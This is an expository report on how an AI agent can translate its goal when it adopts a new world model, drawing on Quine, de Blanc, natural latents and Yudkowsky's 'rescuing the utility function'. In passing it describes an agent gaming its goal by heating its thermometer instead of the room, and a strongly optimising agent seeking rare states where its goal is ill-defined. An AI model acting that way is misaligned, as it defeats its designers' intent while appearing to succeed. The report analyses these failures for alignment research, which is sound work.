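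Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He did not object to linguists' usual preference for "rabbit". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he thought there were good practical reasons for choosing one manual over another, but no fact that made the chosen one correct.

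The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was nothing special. Any body of evidence fits more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. Quine replied that even after people settle on a physical theory, which fixes the physical facts, the choice between translation manuals remains open. An agent in an ontological crisis is in a similar position, because its new ontology may fully describe how the world works without determining which φ to use.

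Quine's alternative translations of "gavagai" could matter to an agent's goal, though he was not writing about goals. Suppose an agent wants as many gavagais as possible over the next ten years, and it must choose between keeping one rabbit alive for all ten years and keeping ten rabbits alive for one year each. The second plan yields more gavagais if they are rabbits, but both plans yield the same number if they are year-long rabbit stages.

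This difference disappears if the agent also reinterprets the words for counting. A manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" has to translate "the same gavagai" as something like "stages of the same rabbit", or it will not fit what the speakers say. Under that manual, two stages of one rabbit count as one gavagai, so the agent prefers ten rabbits after all. The agent will act the same way under rival manuals if it translates the whole goal along with the rest of the language, but it may act differently if it translates one word and leaves the others unchanged.

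Usefulness in conversation is also a weaker test of a translated goal than of a translated sentence. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) describes an imaginary program that translates German into perfect English except that it puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would be very valuable, because anyone could delete the prefix. An agent that made the same error in translating its goal would do the opposite of what its programmers wanted, unless someone noticed the error first.

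### A ring of identical places

Quine's problem can arise inside de Blanc's procedure. The example and argument that follow are this report's own.

Suppose an agent lives on a ring of four places, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. It can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and every place looks the same to its sensors. Its goal is to stand at place 3. It then adopts a new model with four places called a, b, c and d, also in clockwise order. Four maps reproduce every transition and every sensor reading exactly:

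| Map | a | b | c | d | "Stand at place 3" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | stand at c |
| φ₁ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | stand at b |
| φ₂ | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | stand at a |
| φ₃ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | stand at d |

Each map has a perfect score of zero, so the goal has four equally good translations, and each place on the ring is the goal under one of them. Maps that reverse the order of the places do not score zero, because they turn clockwise steps into anticlockwise ones.

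The same thing happens whenever the old model has a symmetry. Let P be a rearrangement of the old states that leaves the old model as it was, so that PT₀ˣP⁻¹ = T₀ˣ for every action x, and A₀P = A₀. Replace φ with Pφ and ψ with ψP⁻¹. Then

ψP⁻¹T₀ˣPφ = ψT₀ˣφ and A₀Pφ = A₀φ,

so the first two terms of the score stay the same. In the other two terms, φT₁ˣψ becomes P(φT₁ˣψ)P⁻¹ and A₁ψ becomes A₁ψP⁻¹. But T₀ˣ equals PT₀ˣP⁻¹ and A₀ equals A₀P⁻¹, so the change amounts to reordering the rows and columns of both matrices in the same way, which leaves their divergence unchanged. The total score is therefore the same, but the translated goal has changed from U∘φ to U∘P∘φ.

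Quine made a similar point about language. He held that one can rearrange all the sentences of a person's language without changing the person's overall dispositions to speak, even though many sentences trade places with others that mean something quite different.

The proof holds for any new model, so making the model more detailed does not help. The agent might learn that place a is next to a staircase, but the old model has no staircase, so the procedure still cannot determine which of the four old places corresponds to a.

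The ring also shows that de Blanc's first two requirements conflict. Rotating the ring changes the names of the old places but not the structure of the model. If φ depends only on structure, a rotation must leave it unchanged, and the only such map sends every new place to all four old ones with a probability of one quarter each. That map is not an isomorphism, so it fails the second requirement. De Blanc's program would return one of the four good maps, but which one would depend on the random numbers it started from. Averaging the four would not help, because every place would then have a value of one quarter and the agent would have no reason to go anywhere.

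Requiring the translation to be consistent does not single out one map either. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) sets out three criteria for consistent translation between the languages of two people who may be aware of different things. It proves that a translation meets them exactly when a single joint set of states can underlie both languages. On the ring, each of the four maps gives such a set by pairing a with 1, 2, 3 or 4, so all four meet the criteria.

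### Exact and near symmetries

Exact symmetries are easy to break. If place 1 is red and the agent can see colours, only one map scores zero, since the agent can find every other place by counting steps from the red one. Quine made the related point that the more directly a sentence depends on what speakers can see and hear, the less its translations can differ. If places 1 and 3 are both red and the others white, two of the four maps still score zero. "Stand at place 3" then has two translations, but "stand at a red place" has only one. A symmetry doesn't make a goal's translation ambiguous if the goal gives the same value to any two states that the symmetry exchanges.

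A detailed model of the real world probably has few exact symmetries, which may be why Bostrom thought that the indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree and probably not very high. Near symmetries are probably much more common, and they cause a different problem.

Suppose the agent's light sensor reads "bright" half the time in three of the four places and 51 per cent of the time in the other. The correct map still scores zero, and each of the three wrong ones scores about 0.0008. That difference is less than a thousandth of what a single badly predicted step added to the score in the corridor, but it alone determines where the agent should stand. If the agent estimated these frequencies from a thousand readings in each place, the typical error in each estimate would be about 1.6 percentage points, larger than the one-point difference it needs to detect. It could easily choose the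 wrong map and have almost no evidence of the mistake.

This happens because the score measures only prediction errors. An error that hardly affects prediction can completely change the goal, while a large prediction error may not affect the goal at all. In the corridor, the middle place fits badly, but that makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end. A cautious designer would check whether all the maps with scores close to the best give the same translated goal.

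### What could break a tie

The most natural tie-breaker is the agent's current belief about its location. Suppose it believes it is at place 1 of the ring when it changes models, so place 3 is two steps clockwise. If the new model already locates the agent at d, only φ₁ sends d to 1, and the goal becomes "stand at b", which is two steps clockwise from d. If the new model does not yet locate the agent, the agent can use any of the four maps, as long as it uses the same one for its belief and its goal. Under φ₀ it concludes that it is at a and should go to c, while under φ₂ it concludes that it is at c and should go to a. Either way, it takes two steps clockwise and stops at the same physical spot.

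This is a principled way to choose, because the agent would have relied on the same belief to pursue its goal before the crisis. De Blanc's score has no term for this belief, but adding one would be simple. If b₀ and b₁ are the agent's probabilities over the old and new states at the same moment, φb₁ should be close to b₀. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in a different setting, similarly distinguishes translations that only convert one ontology's features into another's from those that also preserve the beliefs an observer forms.

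If the agent had no idea where it was on the ring, its beliefs would not break the tie. But then it could not have found place 3 under the old model either, because all the places looked the same. It would therefore have lost nothing by changing ontologies.

The causal history of the goal may help in that case. Perhaps the programmers called a spot "place 3" because they once kept a charger there. If the agent has recorded every step it has taken since it last used the charger, it can retrace them to find the spot. De Blanc's assumption of shared actions makes this possible, because a record of clockwise and anticlockwise steps means the same in both models. Quine excluded this kind of evidence. He identified a person's current language with their present dispositions to respond, and treated earlier experience as part of how they learned it. Someone translating a goal has no reason to exclude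 it, since how the programmers attached a word to the world is relevant to what they wanted.

An argument by Putnam threatens both of these tie-breakers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that adding a constraint to a theory only adds more words, which can also be reinterpreted. Someone could reinterpret "the place where the charger was" by rotating the ring's whole history along with the ring. This is a serious objection if the constraint is a sentence that somebody has to interpret. But the agent's motors turn its wheels in a particular direction however anyone interprets "clockwise", and its record of past steps is connected to the world in the same way. The objection is stronger for concepts far from any sensor or motor, such as justice or the welfare of people not yet born.

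Simplicity is a less reliable guide, though Quine used it. In passages that Bostrom quotes, he says a translator should prefer manuals that give speakers reasonable beliefs, but not if the grammar becomes overcomplicated, because the speakers must have been able to learn the language. He adds that these considerations can conflict and that there is no rule for weighing them. The argument from learning is good, and a similar one applies to goals. Programmers who write a utility function by hand have to understand it, so a translation that made their goal extremely complicated would probably misrepresent what they had in mind. Simplicity is therefore evidence about the programmers, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the four maps of the ring. "Match a with 1" looks simplest only because a and 1 come first in their lists, and the names are arbitrary.

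The philosopher David Lewis suggested that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit its use. For example, "green" means green and not "green until next year and blue afterwards", even though both fit everything that people have said so far. In the same way, "gavagai" would mean rabbit and not undetached rabbit part.

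This would rule out many absurd translations, but to apply it an agent would need a way to recognise natural properties, and Lewis treated naturalness as a basic fact with no further explanation. One attempt to supply a test uses natural latents, hidden variables that account for all the dependence between parts of the world. Even with a good test, naturalness would not help on the ring, where being at place 3 is no more natural than being at place 2. Like the causal theory of reference, it also helps little with a goal such as a comfortable room.

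Another of Lewis's suggestions may be more useful to a designer. He listed six constraints on interpreting a person, including that the person's beliefs and desires should make sense of what the person does. He said that if two radically different interpretations satisfied all the constraints perfectly, some constraint must be missing. He was content to leave minor differences unsettled, and thought that whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits or to rabbit stages might be one of them. For goals, this suggests treating a tie between very different translations as a sign that the requirements on φ are incomplete. In the ring example, the missing requirement was that φ should fit the agent's beliefs or the history of the goal.

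Sometimes an agent will find no reason to prefer one map over another, and its choice will be arbitrary. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, either of which works as long as people stick to the one they have chosen. Similarly, the agent should choose one map, save it, and use it for everything it carries over from the old model. If it instead reran de Blanc's program each morning with new random numbers and translated only its goal, it might stand at a on Monday and at c on Tuesday.

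## Concepts that any successor model is guaranteed to express

De Blanc's procedure compares two finished models, so an agent can use it only once it has the second one. Programmers choosing a goal would like to know sooner which of today's concepts the agent will still be able to express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts can be computed from the information in any model that fully explains the same observations. They start from Quine's indeterminacy, the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still differ completely inside.

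### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same environment. In an ontological crisis, Alice would be the agent before its ontology changes, and Bob would be the same agent afterwards. Each model covers at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with a latent variable (Λᴬ for Alice, Λᴮ for Bob), which the agent infers rather than observes. The two models assign the same probabilities to the observables, but their latents may be entirely different.

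Two properties of a latent matter here:

- A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. An agent that knows Λ then learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
- A latent Λ is *redundant* if each observable alone is enough to work out its value, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small, well-separated regions of the gas, each with a great many molecules. Measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is almost exactly redundant. It also mediates, because the molecules move chaotically. Once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one region don't help her predict the details of the other.

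Many variables have only one of the two properties. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, but it does not mediate, because someone who knows only this and then finds that one region is at 27 will expect the other to be at 27 too. A complete list of every molecule's position in both regions mediates, but nobody could work out the whole list from one region.

### Why a full explanation contains the old concept

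The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through Λ, so since both observables carry the value of Λ′, Λ must carry it too.

The exact case has a short proof. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. (If each had an even chance of being "hot" or "cold", they would disagree half the time.) So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

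A second theorem applies this to translation. Suppose Λᴬ and Λᴮ both mediate, and the two models agree about the observables. Then Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural. The "if" direction follows directly from the first theorem.

The "only if" holds because Bob may use one of the observables as his latent. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, since once Bob knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. If Bob's latent is X₁, he can compute Λᴬ only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone. The same is true of X₂, so a concept that every possible Bob can compute must be redundant. In the gas, Bob's latent could be a full description of the left-hand region, and he could then express only what that region reveals.

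### Two batches of coin flips

Real observations are noisy, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which they illustrate with a coin. Carol thinks the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is 1 if most flips are heads and 0 if most are tails. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Here the bias is the mediator, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is approximately a redundant variable. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second nearly always predicts it, since both batches will have the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half. After seeing the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the median averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

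Let ε_med be the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. The theorem then says that someone who knows Λ has an average remaining uncertainty about Λ′ of at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Carol's case the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so anyone who knows the bias can predict the median almost perfectly. The bound is loose because it includes the redundancy error twice, although only one of the two batches contributes any. Including it once gives 0.058 bits, and calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

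### From a latent to a goal

The paper does not discuss utility functions, but its result is easy to apply to them. Suppose Alice's goal depends only on Λᴬ, and let U assign a number to each value of Λᴬ. The theorem supplies a function φ such that Λᴬ = φ(Λᴮ), so U∘φ assigns a number to every value of Λᴮ. Translating the goal requires a function in this direction, from Λᴮ to Λᴬ.

The agent can also find φ by using its new model to predict X₁ from each value of Λᴮ and applying f₁ to the prediction. By the theorem, every X₁ that the new model allows for a given value of Λᴮ gives the same answer, so φ is unique. The theorem does not cover the goal of standing at place 3 on the ring of identical places, which had four equally good maps. No sensor reading on the ring reveals which place is place 3, so that goal is not redundant.

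The guarantee holds even if the old concept does not mediate, so it covers a goal of keeping the gas above 20 degrees as well as one that uses the exact temperature. One reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* noted that if the AI's latent mediates and the concept people care about is redundant, people could in principle compute that concept from the AI's latent without seeing the observations themselves. Redundancy alone is easy to satisfy, though, since a constant is redundant over anything.

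The theorem covers both of Feyerabend's main examples, temperature and impetus. If a model based on the kinetic theory fully explains why two thermometers in a gas agree, it must determine their reading. For impetus, suppose someone films a stone of known mass drifting through empty space, and films it again an hour later. Each film is enough to calculate mass times velocity, which was the measure of impetus. A Newtonian who explains why the films agree must have a latent that determines this number, which Newtonians call momentum.

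An agent built to maximise impetus could therefore maximise momentum. Feyerabend would deny that the agent had translated the concept, and he could do so while accepting the theorem, because the theorem concerns the values of variables and not their meanings.

The translation that is guaranteed may not be the one the programmers need. For example, suppose the concept is Ptolemy's "planet" and X₁ and X₂ are astronomers' records from two different years. Either set of records shows which lights wander against the stars, so a Copernican model that explains both must determine that list, which is the old list of seven. If the programmers cared instead about what circles the centre, the guarantee would not help them, because the Earth does not appear in the records as a light in the sky.

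### When the predictions differ

An agent usually replaces its ontology because the old one made a wrong prediction, so the old and new models must disagree about some things. The theorem requires them to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For example, classical and quantum physics make different predictions about the light from hot atoms, but they predict the same readings from two thermometers in a living room.

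The same requirement shows where the guarantee stops applying to "mass". Newton's physics predicts that weighing a body at rest will give the same number as dividing its momentum by its velocity in flight. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the second number is 25 per cent larger. The old and new models therefore predict different observations for very fast bodies, which are also the bodies for which the two readings of "mass" differ. When two ways of measuring an old quantity stop giving the same answer, an agent could take that as a warning not to assume that the old concept still has a single translation.

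Near agreement about the observables is not always enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the hardware is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

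For the first agent, the message is a natural latent, with an error of roughly a billionth of a bit. For the second, the input and output have almost nothing in common, so a constant is a natural latent with an equally small error. The two latents differ by a million bits. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, as much evidence as 50 heads in a row would give that a coin has two heads. If the first agent had a goal about the message and then became the second agent, the goal could not be computed from its new latent.

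Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a single experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and that researchers who read about it may then divide the brain into different parts. This is a fair description of a scientific revolution, and it suggests that no theorem of this kind could cover all of them, because a little evidence can change which concepts are worth having. Wentworth and Lorell have partial repairs, and in replies to readers of the 2025 paper they mention a version, based on the lengths of computer programs, that does tolerate approximate agreement.

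### Who chooses the observables?

Philosophers call observation theory-laden when what observers report depends on the theory they hold. On Feyerabend's realist view, a new theory shares no neutral observations with the old one. An agent with fixed sensors seems to avoid this problem, because the pixel values from its camera stay the same when its model of physics changes.

The observables in the gas example, however, are the detailed states of regions of gas rather than pixel values. A classical model describes these states as the positions and velocities of particles, but a quantum model does not. Using thermometer readings instead would give both models the same observables again, but it would limit the guarantee to concepts that instruments can register.

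Both models must also divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains that a rival theory by Sam Eisenstat avoids speaking of observable variables because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Eisenstat starts from "givens", which can be any questions an agent wants to answer, and looks for the best way to organise the answers. Demski compares this to an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer, and for each visitor they fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The best collection of notebooks keeps the pile they carry as small as possible.

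Eisenstat proved that if two agents organise the same given variables almost perfectly, their latents approximately correspond. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, in which a single latent holds everything the given variables have in common. Condensation can handle concepts at several levels, such as clusters of data points that themselves form groups. However, almost perfect organisation isn't always possible. The two agents also need the same given variables, and if one of these is the answer to "is this a diamond?", somebody has already decided what counts as a diamond.

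Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on shared experience. A one-line dictionary entry is enough to convey "horse" between English and Chinese speakers, but a culture that had never seen a horse would need a long description of its anatomy and behaviour. An upgraded agent that keeps its old records shares experience with its earlier self, so its old concepts should be easy to recover. But in Hu's account, concepts compete to explain new experience, and this shifts their boundaries, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. The agent could therefore start from the same examples as before and arrive at a concept with a different boundary.

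The theorem also requires the new model's latent to mediate. In the earlier example, a measurement of the quantum state is equally likely to find the room at 15 degrees or at 25. If two thermometers at opposite ends of the room would always agree, an agent that knows only the quantum state cannot tell which reading will occur, but it can predict one thermometer after seeing the other. The state therefore does not mediate between them, and the theorem does not guarantee that it fixes a temperature. This is the state to which φ₁ and φ₂ assigned different values.

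### What the errors measure

Exact natural latents almost never occur in noisy data. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives a simple example. Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, so both know the same bit. If a fresh random bit replaces Bob's copy with a probability of 1 per cent, their observations still share 0.955 bits of statistical information, but there is no longer any informative variable that both can work out with certainty.

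*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how good the approximation can be. It uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which the error is the information a second view adds about the concept once an agent has the first. Suppose Alice and Bob each watch a long run of rolls of the same loaded die. The die's bias explains everything the two runs have in common. But adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. The post concludes that an AI's version and people's version of any concept they share will each contain something the other lacks.

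For most goals this is less worrying than it sounds. After 1,000 flips of a roughly fair coin, the typical error in an estimate of its bias is 1.6 percentage points, and a second batch of the same size reduces it to 1.1. After a million flips, the error is 0.05 percentage points, and a second million reduces it to 0.035. The second batch provides half a bit of information in both cases, but only a very unusual goal would depend on the difference between 0.05 and 0.035.

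It is still unsettled whether the weaker form of redundancy is enough for a guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that any latent that meets it has a counterpart that meets the strict form almost as well, but the proof had a fatal flaw. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes his work with Jeremy Gillen to repair it. In their numerical tests, the best strict latent never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best weak one. But the strict latents they found were either constants or copies of one observable. Neither is much use for stating a goal, so a low error does not show that a latent is a useful concept.

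A tiny average error can also hide a complete failure in a rare state. In Carol's example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up only 6 per cent of the range. With a fair coin, knowing the bias gives almost no information about the median, so the uncertainty is about one bit rather than the average of 0.04. An agent that made only fair coins would face that uncertainty every time. Similarly, if a state has a probability of one in a million and the new model leaves an old two-valued concept wholly undecided there, that state adds only a millionth of a bit to the average, but an agent that optimises strongly may seek it out.

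*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a stronger condition that might help. Its example is a prediction that averages several models of share prices. If "market conditions" is a natural latent for the average whatever the weights, then it is approximately natural in each model. It would fail this test if one model output random prices. Designers could test a goal's concepts in the same way, by giving heavy weight to normally rare situations, but the test can cover only situations that somebody has thought to include.

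### Which goal terms might qualify

Temperature is a good candidate, as are other quantities that leave the same trace in many places. Any fragment of a diamond has the same crystal structure, so "diamond" may qualify. An animal's species may too, because nearly all of its cells carry the relevant DNA. However, in an earlier introduction, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell warn that nearly all their examples have subtleties that could stop them from being natural latents as stated.

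Redundancy also gives some protection against sensor tampering, which was de Blanc's objection to goals stated in terms of percepts. An agent whose goal is to have a room at 20 degrees could hold a candle under its only thermometer. With two thermometers, it would have to heat both. If it does, the recipe for φ gives the wrong answer, because f₁ and f₂ both return 20 while the room stays cold. Measuring the air temperature throughout the room would make this tampering pointless, because the agent would have to heat all the air, which is what the programmers wanted.

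Many of the things people care about leave weaker traces. A person's pain usually shows in their face and heart rate, but a patient who is conscious and paralysed during an operation may be in agony with an expressionless face. A promise may survive only in one person's memory. A trial leaves many copies of the verdict, but no single part of the record may be enough to tell whether the trial was fair. The reader who suggested computing human concepts from an AI's latent also noted that people often care about things that data from typical sensors is far from determining.

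A concept that fails the test may still be translatable. The proof that redundancy is necessary relies on the worst possible Bob, whose latent might be just a copy of X₁, and an agent that has just improved its understanding of the world is unlikely to be so limited. Place 3 on the ring was not redundant, but the agent could still find it by using its belief about where it was. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows that there might be no faithful mapping between the models inside a neural network and those in a human mind, but considers this unlikely because researchers can already recognise so much inside such networks.

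## The case that translating a goal is a choice that can be made well or badly

Facts about how people used a word, how two models match and what the data determine can rule out many translations of a goal, but they often leave several possible. On one view, this is because what to value after a change of ontology is partly a question about values. On this view, no theorem or discovery in physics can answer the question alone, but people can still have good or bad reasons for their answers. Yudkowsky defends a version of this view in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which is mostly about people and occasionally about machines.

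### Valuing warmth in a world of particles

Yudkowsky imagines that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside them to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Nobody gets a pleasant feeling from picturing particles bouncing around, however fast. A person might conclude that heat does not exist, that the feel of warm water is an illusion, and that what everybody valued was never there.

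The person could also conclude that warmth has parts, and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky calls this "rescuing the utility function". He recommends that people who learn that X consists of Y feel about Y as they felt about X, unless they have a particular reason not to. People whose emotions don't respond to the new description can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of particles in random motion. This is rebinding, which means attaching the value once placed on an old concept to something described in the new ontology.

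The default is modeled on a rule about scientific theories. Astronomers expect a new theory to predict the same sunrises as the old one. Similarly, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that "there is no such thing as heat" conflates the fact that the universe contains no fundamental heat with the value judgement that only fundamental heat could be worth having. Physics does not support that judgement. Any argument that moves from "the old concept applies to nothing" to "nothing here is worth pursuing" has the same gap.

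In this example, physics supplies the translation map φ, because it explains how to work out how warm something is from the state of its particles. The default adds that the agent should use U∘φ instead of giving every state the same value. The default therefore can't help an agent find φ where science hasn't already supplied it.

An agent can also apply the default badly. For example, it might forget the word "disordered" and rebind warmth to kinetic energy of any kind. A one-kilogram stone thrown at 40 metres per second has 800 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as it takes to warm the stone by one degree, so the agent would value throwing a cold stone at that speed about as much as warming it by one degree. No one who values warmth would accept that translation. Even good physics leaves more than one candidate, such as thermal energy and temperature. A lukewarm bath contains more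 thermal energy than a cup of boiling tea but has a lower temperature. People call the tea hotter, which gives them a reason to choose temperature.

In Yudkowsky's harder case, people have valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. When they learn the difference, they might go on valuing both, or they might feel differently about chillies. Warmth alone is an easy case, and *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that discussions of AI usually choose examples like this, where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

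### Why consistency is not enough

To explain what kind of reason supports the default, Yudkowsky compares three agents:

- A confused agent has feelings about warmth, has learned the physics and doesn't know what to make of it. It wants to resolve the tension.
- An indifferent agent has no feelings about warmth and doesn't want any.
- A reconciled agent feels about disordered kinetic energy as people once felt about warmth.

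The indifferent agent and the reconciled agent are both consistent, and neither wants to change. If the confused agent cared only about becoming consistent, it would have no reason to become one rather than the other. No argument would persuade the indifferent agent to value heat, but this is not evidence that it is right, because no argument would persuade the reconciled agent to stop valuing heat either. Yudkowsky is addressing the confused agent, which still cares about warmth and can see that it would be strange to end up caring about nothing.

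A critic could say that the default merely restates the wish to keep the value. On this view, people should care about moving particles because they cared about warmth and that is what warmth is, but the caring carries over only because people would rather it did. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this. He notes that the word "should" in the default may itself need rescuing, if people once took rightness to be a basic property of the universe. He says this could be called circular, but could equally be called self-consistent. A person has to start from the intuitions they have, and can check afterwards that the view they reach still supports itself.

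This reply is reasonable, but the indifferent agent would also pass its final check. The reply therefore depends on its initial appeal to intuition, which works only on someone who has the intuition. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own emotions, because someone half persuaded by an argument to stop caring can later start caring again. A utility function in a computer program has no feelings that could reverse the change. AIXI-atomic, for instance, was perfectly consistent in its indifference to ordinary diamond. An AI will rescue its goal only if its designers have built it to do so.

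The critic is also wrong to say that the default merely restates the wish to keep a value. Someone with that wish still has to decide what to attach the value to. The default is to attach it to whatever the valued thing really consisted of, even if something else looks more like the old picture of it.

### Going back to before a false theory

In the eighteenth century many scientists believed that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. Suppose someone who accepted this theory came to believe that caloric was what made warm things good. On learning that caloric does not exist, this person could find the thing most like it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better to go back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attach it to the random motion of particles.

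The choice would change what the person does. According to the caloric theory, people can move caloric around but can't create it, so someone who valued the total amount in the world had no reason to light a fire. If they go back to valuing warmth, they have a reason to light one.

Yudkowsky's real-life example is the belief that an act is right because God commands it. A believer who loses faith could despair, obey whatever most resembles a god, or return to the feelings about right and wrong that that belief was supposed to explain and work out how they apply to a world without God. Each response is consistent on its own terms, but Yudkowsky expects a confused person to find the last most appealing.

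An agent can return to an earlier stage of its goal only if there was one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the feeling that right actions are those commanded by an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they can't return to an earlier stage, because the mistake is part of the feeling. They might decide to obey queens who merely know a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. An AI with a handwritten utility function is in much the same position. The agent that kept phlogiston out of a sickroom couldn't return to an earlier wish for breathable air, because only the chemists who built it had that wish.

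### Which explicit beliefs to keep

Some moral theories don't depend on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky describes Alice, who believes strongly in private property and then becomes troubled that property is made of atoms. Even her body exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with an atmosphere that nobody owns. Her theory never relied on a false view of matter, so she can say that she owns a changing collection of atoms and keep the rest of it, though she could also start again from her raw feelings about ownership and deserved rewards.

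Anyone else trying to work out what Alice would want if she knew more has to decide how much of her thinking to preserve. Yudkowsky leaves this question open. That person might preserve explicit moral theories unless this required an enormous stretch, distrust any theory that people reached by fragile reasoning, or preserve only the feelings that came before all theory.

There is a good case for preserving a lot. Alice would not feel much helped by an adviser who threw out convictions that contained no error. Much of what people admire in their own morality also consists of explicit beliefs they were not born with, such as the belief that all thinking beings should have rights. However, Yudkowsky says that people are very bad at constructing moral theories and that most current ones are incoherent, evil or both.

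He also suggests that the answer may depend on results that nobody can yet compute. A method that kept only raw feelings might produce selfish and angry values, while one that kept explicit theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to hell. One person could review the results and reject any that were horrifying, but an ancient Greek given this job might have been horrified by a future that placed little value on a glorious death in battle.

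The history of slavery shows why no simple rule will do. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped cause opposition to slavery, through the belief that God created all souls equal. A former believer who reverted to values that predate every false belief might lose that opposition along with the theology. Almost everyone would reject this result because of what they value now. Deciding how far back to go is a moral judgement, even though historians can establish which beliefs led to which.

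### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Redrawing a category can settle a question of value without anyone noticing. Arbital illustrates this with the agent that wants to make diamond. When it learns nuclear physics, it discovers that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than ordinary ones, which makes them heavier but doesn't change how they bond. If the agent defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, it has also decided that diamond made of carbon-14 is as good as any other.

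The old goal gives no reason to include or exclude carbon-14, because the programmers who wrote "carbon" didn't know about neutrons, but their purpose might give one. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Programmers who wanted diamonds to last forever would have a good reason to exclude it, but those who wanted to cut glass would not.

Yudkowsky thinks people face the same problem with chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, and then discover that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Suppose everyone agrees that chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and lack recursive language, the ability to build sentences inside sentences. A definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities must still include or exclude chimpanzees. Whoever writes it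 decides how much chimpanzees matter, even if the work looks like neuroscience.

Yudkowsky concludes that rebinding a goal could require considerations as varied as those people weigh when they think about chimpanzees. He suggests separating the borderline cases from the formal part of the problem, which is how an agent would find carbon in its new ontology if carbon had only one isotope. This would be progress, but for a goal about people, the formal part might be only a small part of the work.

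### Does a thing's value pass to its parts?

The default assumes that if warmth matters, then so does the motion that constitutes it. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the opposite direction, though about survival rather than ontological crises. He claimed that if one fact just consists in certain others, only the others can matter. His example is a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. If the heartbeat doesn't matter in itself, Parfit thinks it can't be made to matter by the fact that people may correctly call the patient "alive", since that would treat language as more important than reality.

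Mark Johnston, Parfit's critic, used the same reasoning as in the default. He argued that if being alive is valuable, the heartbeat is valuable because it constitutes being alive. He also argued that Parfit's principle leads to nihilism, because it implies that nothing matters if everything consists in facts about particles and those facts don't matter in themselves.

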